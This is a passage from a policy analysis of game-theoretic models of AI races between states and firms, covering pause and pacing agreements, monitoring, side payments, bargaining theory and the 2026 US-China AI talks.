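| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Gan makes clear that the dates, such as month 18.9, come from invented payoffs and costs, so they should not be used to plan a treaty. The finding that response time shrinks is better supported, because it assumes only that computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still. It would not apply to an agreement that also froze the stock of chips. The last row implies that an agreement between the United States and China would not start if they are close to equal, although halving the cost of monitoring would allow one.

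Gan also questions Aarne and Petrie's assumption that a state will resume racing once it catches the other cheating. With the payoffs above it will, because 1 is more than 0.6. But in the scenario from which the model takes its timing, an immediate race carries about an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a government that discovered a violation would rather keep waiting than race. Its rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to resume racing becomes credible after about six months. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

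In Aarne and Petrie's formula, more danger always makes an agreement more stable. This is because the formula gives defeat a value of 0, so the victim of a violation loses nothing by racing in response. If a government could survive defeat but probably not a race, great danger would weaken the threat to race that was supposed to deter both sides from violating the agreement.

### Moving at the speed of safety research

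*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can pause, race, or choose any speed in between. Its results may also apply to the United States and China.

Safety research sets a threshold that rises at a steady pace, slower than the maximum speed of development. There is no danger while the more capable player stays at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, which is a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends both players' profits. The hazard can grow with how far the player is above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety research catches up. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

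Suppose that developing at full speed raises a player's profits by 20 per cent a year, that a rival developing at full speed lowers them by 10 per cent a year, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. For simplicity, let the hazard be the same at any distance above the threshold.

If both players slow from full speed to half speed, each loses 10 points of growth from its own development and regains 5 because its rival has slowed too. The net loss is 5 points, so both are better off slowing down if the hazard they avoid is above 5 per cent a year. A leader that slows down while its rival carries on loses the full 10 points, so it will do this, at least for a while, only if the hazard is above 10 per cent.

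Racing is an equilibrium only when the hazard rate is below 10 per cent, and permanent pacing only when it is above 5 per cent, so both are equilibria between those figures. In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α is the growth in profits from a player's own development, and β is the loss from its rival's. When the hazard rises with distance, the paper converts it into a single equivalent rate and compares that with the cutoffs.

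In the middle region, the outcome depends on the players' expectations. A threat to race forever after any violation can keep them at the safe pace, much as punishment sustains restraint in RAND's repeated game.

Players may not start pacing even where pacing is an equilibrium. If they are already far past the threshold, they lose growth by pausing while still facing the danger from existing systems. With a hazard of 8 per cent and a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, two evenly matched rivals will keep racing unless safety research can catch up within about a year. An agreement to pace development could therefore come too late to be worth keeping, even for players who would have kept it if they had signed earlier.

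### Work that the rival cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each player can see how capable the other is. AI companies, however, develop and use models internally before releasing them. The paper therefore adds a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A player that breaks the agreement can race unobserved for the length of the delay. By the time the rival responds, the violator has a permanent lead, because both move at full speed from then on.

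In the numerical example, the longest delay at which pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing can hold at any delay |

These delays shrink in proportion as the growth rates, the discount rate and the hazards rise together. If all of them were ten times as high, the 10.5 months would become about one month and the 3.5 years about four months. So although the delays look long compared with the months for which a company might keep a model to itself, secrecy is a bigger problem in a fast-moving field like AI.

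The paper's remedy is to let outsiders see unreleased work, for example by having companies host evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This is an argument for governments to inspect training runs instead of waiting to see what the other country launches. The paper assumes that an undeployed model brings neither profit nor danger, but a laboratory can use such a model to speed up its research and can also lose control of it.

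Besides catching violators, monitoring can make a government's own restraint visible to the other side. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm will stop first only if its rival will soon learn of it and follow. If the rival would learn too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The paper then lets each firm suspect that its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria, and when trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A government may thus have reason to welcome inspectors even if it has no worries about the other side.

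### How people play a repeated race

All these models assume that players work out their best replies. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, whose overall payoffs were used earlier to test the threshold method, shows how people behave from round to round. In each round, two participants each chose Safe or Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe earned 2.4 points if the other player chose Safe and 2 if the other chose Unsafe. Choosing Safe earned 1 point if the other player chose Safe and 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps along the track, and Safe 1 step. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

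Each round, taken alone, is a deadlock game because Unsafe is the dominant choice and two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. The only reason to choose Safe is to reduce the risk of a setback at the end.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people to get their 338 participants. Most of the others dropped out, ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's taste for gambles would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and 64 per cent of the time in a group that faced a risk of 10 per cent.

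*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* offers weak, exploratory evidence for the claim in its title. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step a player was behind was associated with 34 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out how the player began the game. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

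The game's rules may also explain part of this behavior. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up can choose Unsafe for the extra points at no risk. That player isn't acting from fear of falling behind, and the choice would not be risk-free in a race where a catastrophe would hit the loser too.

There is better evidence that players copied each other. A player who had just chosen Safe had about 80 per cent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But in the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people liked to play Unsafe anyway.

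### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively, and three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 per cent of the time. People chose it 56 per cent of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54 per cent.

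Players with similar averages still played differently. The researchers compared all the races with eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fit just three and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fit none. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is much closer to the sharp thresholds of game theory than anything the human players did.

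Adding a description of the company's executive as cautious or daring changed the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model, so these rates should not be read as fixed attitudes to risk. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small open model that was not among the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. A model's moves can therefore look sensible even when it isn't tracking the race correctly.

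### From laboratory players to governments

Experiments like these are most useful for testing assumptions that the models share. One is that players respond to a violation in kind. Deterrence depends on this in every model above, and the human results give it some support. Another is that players become more careful as the danger grows. The human players were barely more careful when the danger was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, which is a reason to doubt that rising estimates of AI risk alone would keep an agreement together.

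But neither experiment included an agreement, and the players saw each other's choices after every round, so there were no violations or hidden choices for an inspector to find. The results therefore can't show how quickly violations must be detected, or whether people would pay to detect them.

The stakes were also small, with a £2 prize for winning the race. A government would be risking its own population and everyone else's, and it would decide over months while its ministries and intelligence services argued about what the rival was doing. That process might be more careful than one person at a screen, or more suspicious. We can learn even less about governments from the language models, although the models' sensitivity to wording is a reason for ministries to be cautious about using them to rehearse a negotiation.

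A more relevant experiment would let pairs of players agree on a limit, then vary how long a violation stayed hidden and how much it cost to check for one. That would directly test the condition in Aarne and Petrie's model, at least for people playing for money.

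## Offering access to technology in return for restraint

Better inspection cannot help if one government would rather have no agreement. In the compute-limit example with weights on safety of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, A limits compute alone, and the payoffs are 2.4 for A and 8.2 for B. If both limited compute, A would get 8 and B would get 6.5. B's limit would raise A's payoff by 5.6 and lower B's by 1.7, so A could compensate B for joining and still come out ahead.

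Economists call access to technology offered in return for restraint a side payment. Governments can also link issues by settling two subjects in one deal, so that each side concedes on the subject it cares less about. For example, a government might accept a compute limit in return for access to the other's AI models.

Suppose for now that B gains one point for each point A gives up. Any transfer between 1.7 and 5.6 points then leaves both governments better off than no deal.

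### Splitting the gain

The best-known prediction of where in that range they will settle comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. A bargainer's gain is its payoff from the deal minus its payoff at the disagreement point. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the two sides choose the deal for which the product of their gains is largest. If A pays t, the product is

(5.6 − t) × (t − 1.7)

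| Payment | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.38 |
| 3.65 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 3.80 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.98 |

The product peaks halfway between 1.7 and 5.6, at 3.65. A ends up with 4.35 and B with 10.15.

Nash derived the rule from a few conditions, or axioms.

- The bargainers never settle on a deal if another available deal would be better for both.
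- If some deals they would have rejected become unavailable, they still choose the same deal.
- If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Multiplying all of one side's payoffs by the same positive number does not change the deal.

To see why these conditions lead to the product, we can rescale the payoffs so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and the first one could have a product above 1. We can then add imaginary deals until the set is symmetric, still with no total above 2. By symmetry, the bargainers choose a gain of 1 each, and removing the imaginary deals does not change their choice.

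Nash was predicting what two highly rational, equally skilled bargainers would agree to if each fully knew the other's preferences, and the result need not look fair. If B's weight on safety were 0.4 instead of 0.3, B would lose only 0.6 by joining, and the amount A gives it would fall to 3.1. So B has a reason to appear less worried about AI than it is, and A may give too much because it cannot observe how worried B really is.

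The assumption that A and B value the payment equally is also strong. In this example, a point of national advantage is worth 0.4 to A and 0.7 to B. Suppose A compensates B by sharing technology that lets B pull ahead without more compute. By Nash's rule, A would give up all 5 advantage points it has under mutual limits. B would then have 10 points and A none, the same as if only A adopted limits, but the safety score would be 10 instead of 4. Compared with A adopting limits alone, A's payoff would rise from 2.4 to 6 and B's from 8.2 to 10.

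Linking issues creates value when each side gives up things the other values more. In Nash's example of a barter between two people, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, and both gain. But if what A gives up is worth less to B than about 30 per cent of its value to A, A cannot offer enough to bring B into the agreement.

### Patience and the option to leave

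*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling that Nash's solution leaves out. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a gain. A player who refuses a proposal makes the next one, and both players lose something by waiting. Let d₁ be the value today, to the first proposer, of one point received in the next round, and let d₂ be the same for the other player.

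A proposer has to offer just enough to make waiting pointless. If the first player keeps x when it proposes, and the second keeps y when it proposes, then 1 − x = d₂y and 1 − y = d₁x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

In the example, the gain to divide is 5.6 − 1.7 = 3.9. If A proposes first and both discount factors are 0.9, A keeps 53 per cent of the gain and transfers 3.55 to B. If B's discount factor is 0.95 instead, A keeps 34 per cent and transfers 4.26. A government that expects a catastrophe soon may find delay harder to bear than one that does not, and would then offer more for the same limit.

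*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects Nash's axiomatic approach to bargaining with the strategic approach, which models offers and counteroffers. The pressure to settle can come from impatience or from a risk that the talks will break down. Either way, the outcome approaches a Nash solution as that pressure becomes very small.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) argue in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that the disagreement point should represent what each side gets while the dispute continues. In a wage dispute, for example, it is what the workers and the firm receive during a strike. An outside option is what a side could get by leaving the negotiations for good, and it matters only if it is better than the deal on offer.

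Suppose B could leave the talks and buy technology from a third country, for a payoff of 9. B already gets 10.15 from the Nash split, so it would stay, and A would not need to pay more. If the alternative were worth 11, A would have to pay 4.5 to match it. If it were worth more than 12.1, A would do better to let B leave. An analyst who treated the alternative worth 9 as the disagreement point would wrongly predict a payoff of 10.55 for B.

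In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside-option prediction with real bargainers and found that it performed well against the conventional method. The prediction is less secure in theory, because Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, find other equilibria with different prices and costly delays when a seller can choose between two buyers.

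A might instead try to make it worse for B if the talks fail. If A could bind itself to race unless B signed, the disagreement point would be 2 for A and 3.5 for B. Under Nash's rule, the payment would then fall from 3.65 to 1.5, leaving B with 8, slightly less than it gets when A limits alone. But the threat is credible only if A cannot take it back, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, like the economist Thomas Schelling, doubt that bargainers can often make such commitments.

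Governments also keep making choices about AI while they negotiate. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) studies bargaining in which the players play one round of a game after every refused offer. In one example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 0.6, a lone cooperator gets −0.2, and mutual defection gives both players zero. If both players are patient, they can split the gain from a deal about equally in one equilibrium. In another, one player cooperates alone whenever the other refuses an offer, receives compensation later, and ends up with only about 30 per cent of the gain.

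If the lone defector gets 0.9 and the lone cooperator −1.1, that equilibrium disappears because the compensation would exceed the value of the one-sided restraint, and the players agree immediately. A government that restrains itself during talks may therefore weaken its position, depending on the payoffs.

### Making the payment depend on compliance

So far B has kept its side of the bargain. If A pays everything at the start, it has no reason to.

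| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| A pays 3.65 and B keeps the limit | 4.35 | 10.15 |
| A pays 3.65 and B breaks the limit | −1.25 | 11.85 |

B gains 1.7 by breaking the limit. Increasing the payment would not help, since B keeps it either way. A can foresee this, so it will not pay.

Instalments can solve the problem. Treat the payoffs as yearly, and suppose that A pays at the start of each year but stops for good if it finds that B broke the limit. B then gains 1.7 in the year it cheats and loses t − 1.7 in every later year. If d is the value to B today of one point next year, B keeps the limit when

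d × t ≥ 1.7

With a payment of 3.65, B complies if d is at least 0.47. With a payment of 2, d must be at least 0.85. A payment barely large enough to make B sign is therefore too small to make it comply, unless B is extremely patient. A also has a reason to keep paying, because B would drop its limit as soon as A missed an instalment. However, the agreement must not have a known final year, or it would unravel backward from that year, like the repeated race in RAND's model.

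The condition assumes that B loses everything when A stops paying. Technology is often harder to take back. If B keeps benefits worth m a year after A cuts it off, the condition becomes

d × (t − m) ≥ 1.7

If d is 0.9 and t is 3.65, m can be at most 1.76, so A must be able to withdraw slightly more than half the value of what it provides.

This makes the form of access important. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor use, slow it down or shut it off. If it releases the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone who has them can run the model independently. *Toward a Dual-Risk Framework for AI Governance* (Argüello, 2025) calls such a release a point of no return unless enforceable international measures exist. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that a recipient of know-how can likewise keep, use and pass it on after a single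 transfer. Access to chips can be partly withdrawn, since B keeps those it has but will eventually want newer ones.

### Sharing knowledge with a laggard

In the instalment scheme, A keeps paying because B can always go back to racing. But a country that stops its research for years may fall so far behind that this threat no longer worries its rival. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose that the leader share part of its knowledge instead of paying cash, which keeps the laggard close enough to compete. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

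In the model, two states, a leader and a laggard, play over many rounds. In each round, a state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. A discovery brings a steady income, which the leader keeps for itself if it alone has made the discovery and splits with the laggard once both have the knowledge. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The state that makes that discovery receives a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

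Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts researching, both go back to the race. While the deal holds, the leader is sure of reaching transformative AI first, and the laggard gains knowledge without the expense of research. Accidents are also less frequent because only one state is trying out new technology.

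Whether both governments want this deal depends on the gap. In one numerical example, research has a 40 per cent chance of success per round, a discovery adds 0.9 per round to a government's payoff, and losing the race reduces it by 4 per round.

| Leader's advantage | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Would share | Would rather race | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would share | Would stop | Deal |
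| 3 or more | Would rather withhold | Would stop | Race |

A laggard only one discovery behind the leader has too good a chance of winning the race to accept restraint in return for technology. A laggard further back would accept, but the leader doesn't fear it enough to offer the deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

A large lead does not end the race by itself. For a distant laggard, a round of research brings benefits worth about 3.4 and losses of 1.25, including the accidents it can expect to suffer, so it carries on even with no hope of winning. The leader gains about 8.6 by keeping one discovery to itself and would lose only about 2.7 from the laggard's accidents. Only the risk of losing the race can give the leader a reason to share, and that risk shrinks as its lead grows.

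In Stafford and Trager's model, a bigger prize for coming first can make a deal possible, because the leader shares technology in return for certainty that it will win. When they reduce the cost of losing from 4 to 1 per round, the leader refuses to share at any gap. In RAND's model, by contrast, a bigger prize makes restraint harder.

The effect occurs only when ordinary AI discoveries are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind either gives up on its own or accepts a deal that the leader offers to avoid accidents. If they are worth a great deal, the laggard does neither, however far behind it is. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) argues that unequal capabilities, together with uncertainty, prevent robust cooperation on new technologies. In Stafford and Trager's model, however, some inequality makes the exchange possible,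 since equals would have nothing to share.

### When access strengthens a competitor

Cash payments fail in some cases where sharing technology works. If the leader pays cash instead of sharing, each discovery it makes widens the gap, until the laggard is too far behind to race and the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would go back to racing before then. The leader foresees that too, so they never make a deal. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. In other cases, cash works and sharing does not.

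Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could also let the laggard use a technology without teaching it how the technology works, for example through an online service. The leader can switch off this access, which helps make the laggard comply. But the laggard learns little from it and may fall further behind, so it has less protection if the leader later cuts it off. If the leader shares knowledge instead and the deal fails, the laggard returns to the race with everything it has received, and is only as far behind as when the deal began.

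The model probably understates this danger in one respect. Shared knowledge moves the laggard forward without speeding up its own research, but advanced chips or an AI system that can do research would speed it up. If a leader offered either in return for restraint, a gap of two discoveries might no longer protect the leader.

The deal does not require perfect monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can research in secret, but an accident or extensive use of the results would expose it. The deal can still hold if transformative AI is many rounds away, or if accidents are likely or damaging. In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share something at fixed intervals. This deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a while may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from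 cheating.

The historical precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected that they would get nothing in return. The final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, obliges the parties to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here, because several states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but not so close that they would refuse a deal.

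About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have them, but it is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to shared technology, since alliances also protected many of the states that held back. Some studies have found that civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty traded technology for restraint, since the United States was not committed to helping every member and did help some non-members. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to getting the treaty accepted. Even if they are right, the nuclear powers already had the weapon they were asking others to give up, whereas a leader in AI would be asking for restraint before anyone knew what the final discovery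 would be.

### Cheaper computing power

A could also pay by making compute cheaper for B. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how the price of compute affects spending on safety when there is no agreement to restrain anyone. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the risk of a disaster. Leaving out constants,

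performance = (compute for performance)^β

safety = (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

If a developer multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by c, safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, doubling all compute raises the odds of avoiding disaster by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5. If θ is 1.5, it lowers them by 16 per cent, because the added performance increases risk by more than the added safety spending reduces it. For identical developers, a higher price of compute therefore makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody knows whether that is true of the most advanced AI systems, and Jensen and colleagues had only thin evidence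 on how safety improves with compute.

Discounts for one developer have less predictable effects. A very large discount makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer is far enough ahead to be careful. A small one may only intensify the race. In an example where one developer is twice as productive as the other, Jensen and colleagues halve the price for one or both. When θ is moderately high, helping the more productive developer is safest, because helping the weaker one narrows the gap and leads both to take less care. When θ is higher still, no discount is safest.

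It might seem obvious that any discount should go to whoever worries most about safety. That is right if one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does, and only the winner can cause a disaster. But if they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less worried one. With an advantage, that developer has less reason to cut corners, and the more worried one won't cut many anyway. (Jensen and colleagues checked these results on a wide range of numbers instead of proving them, and their developers cannot leave the race.)

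In the example with A and B, cheap compute for B could therefore make both countries less safe if B exceeded its limit. A cap on training compute also makes extra chips worth less to B, unless B can use them for something the cap allows, such as running finished models for its businesses.

### Longer agreements and harder bargaining

Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce but, as Fearon pointed out, gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. One extra point a year indefinitely is worth about 10 points today at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and about 20 at 5 per cent.

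In his model there are two possible deals, and each state holds out for the one it prefers until one gives in. Either state can then cheat. The longest delay in detecting violations that an agreement can survive is proportional to 1/r, where r is the discount rate and a lower r means more patience. Halving r therefore doubles the time inspectors have to catch a cheat.

But the expected time spent bargaining is also proportional to 1/r. If the states do not agree at once, it is

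(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the first state's yearly payoffs from the deal it prefers and from the other deal, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement. With x = 1, y = 0 and c₁ = c₂ = 5, a discount rate of 10 per cent gives an expected delay of one year and a 63 per cent chance of agreement within the first year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the expected delay is two years and the chance falls to 39 per cent.

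These are the longest delays in the model, and other equilibria have shorter ones. Fearon also admits that the result depends on there being only two possible deals. In Rubinstein's model, where the players can propose any split and know each other's preferences, they agree immediately however patient they are. Long delays can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a side can then hold out to prove that it can do without one. That seems closer to negotiations over AI, where each government can only guess how much the others fear an accident.

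The Cold War offers some support for this. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, and American officials said that arms limits would be unenforceable. But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was holding out for better terms. He believed that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production, and wrote in 1955 that this bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished." By the time of the first strategic arms limitation talks, which led to agreements in 1972, satellites had made it much easier to check compliance. The main obstacle then was agreeing on which missiles would count and how many each side could have.

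Fearon adds that states usually agree quickly on short-term matters, such as joint action to support a currency, while disputes over borders can last for decades. A trial agreement of a year or two might therefore be the easiest way for two governments to start exchanging technology for a compute limit. B would have less reason to haggle over how much technology it receives, but it would also have less to lose by breaking the limit.

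## The United States and China talks of 2026

The exchanges of technology for restraint in the previous section are hypothetical. The closest real counterpart is a series of talks between the United States and China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to discuss AI regularly and to warn each other of incidents, but set no limits on computing power or what models can do.

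### From Geneva to Shenzhen

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that the first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

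At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic set up a programme to help selected organisations defend themselves, but included no Chinese institutions and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

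Officials held a first session in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. At that session, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the result as the seventh of eight items. The countries would establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

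The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which has almost the same wording but refers to "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses this term for AI in general, not for the far more capable systems in the moratorium model.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

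In early December, Trump said that Xi planned to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, as AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports. That would be their fourth meeting of the year.

### What they agreed and how anyone could check it

| Subject | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether either side must act on what it learns |
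| Incident channel | To set one up | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert |
| Military decisions | Human involvement, according to Bessent | Which actions count as "major", how to check compliance |
| Joint guardrails | To create some, according to Trump | Their content, timing and application |
| Computing power and capabilities | Nothing | Everything |

None of the announcements provides for inspections or penalties. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define "incident". By mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

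The military understanding is the least well documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. Bessent referred in the same sentence to "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which could be very different commitments. In late November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

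The 2024 nuclear statement was narrower but better documented. The White House published it and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

### Why the United States may not want a limit

Governments don't publish their payoffs, so how they rank outcomes has to be inferred from what officials say and do. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent said "We must stay ahead" and Trump said "whoever wins SI wins".

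These remarks suggest that the American government would most like only China to be limited, and would prefer a race to a mutual limit. For strict limits on capabilities, this ranking fits the game known as deadlock. American export controls are consistent with the ranking because they restrict China's computing power but not America's, and the United States can impose them without China's consent.

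The evidence is not conclusive, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse to slow down alone. The difference is that it would accept a mutual limit if it could verify compliance. None of the announcements mentions such an offer, so there is no public record of the United States rejecting one. Trump also said after Shenzhen that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He may therefore accept limits only if they cost little.

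### China's reasons for caution

China is publicly more open to joint control. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

China has also named many of the dangers that worry American researchers. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao describes the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a Chinese standards committee. The framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers validate safety during training. It is only guidance, but binding rules let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public.

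China has reason to be wary of proposals from a stronger rival. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for frontier development to be "paced", with independent evaluators inside laboratories. He also supports measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the proposal's effect on competition as well as its safety benefits. When Reuters asked about the proposal on 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry criticised "threat narratives" and vicious competition but took no position on pacing.

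Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the Washington summit that fairness meant not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". The remark appears in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a China Watch supplement in the Los Angeles Times, not in the newspaper's own reporting. A cap that froze both countries at their present level would leave China in second place, though it might not if it came with better access to chips. The table gives plausible rankings of the outcomes, with 4 as the best.

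| Outcome | United States | China, if the cap preserves the gap | China, if the cap comes with chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other country limits | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both limit | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither limits | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Only this country limits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With these rankings, neither country limits its AI whichever column is right for China, so the failure to agree on a cap is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. As long as Washington refuses, Xi can also call for joint control without having to show how much China would give up.

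Deadlock could also arise if both sides are optimistic about a race. As in the compute-limit example, suppose the countries divide 10 points of advantage and a mutual limit raises the safety score from 0 to 10. A limit at today's level gives the United States 7 points of advantage and China 3. If both expect a race to end with the same division, both prefer the limit as long as they give safety any weight. But if the United States expects to reach 9 and China expects to reach 5, each believes it would gain 2 points by racing. Both then prefer the race if their weight on safety is below one sixth, even though their forecasts cannot both be right, since they add up to 14 points and only 10 are available.

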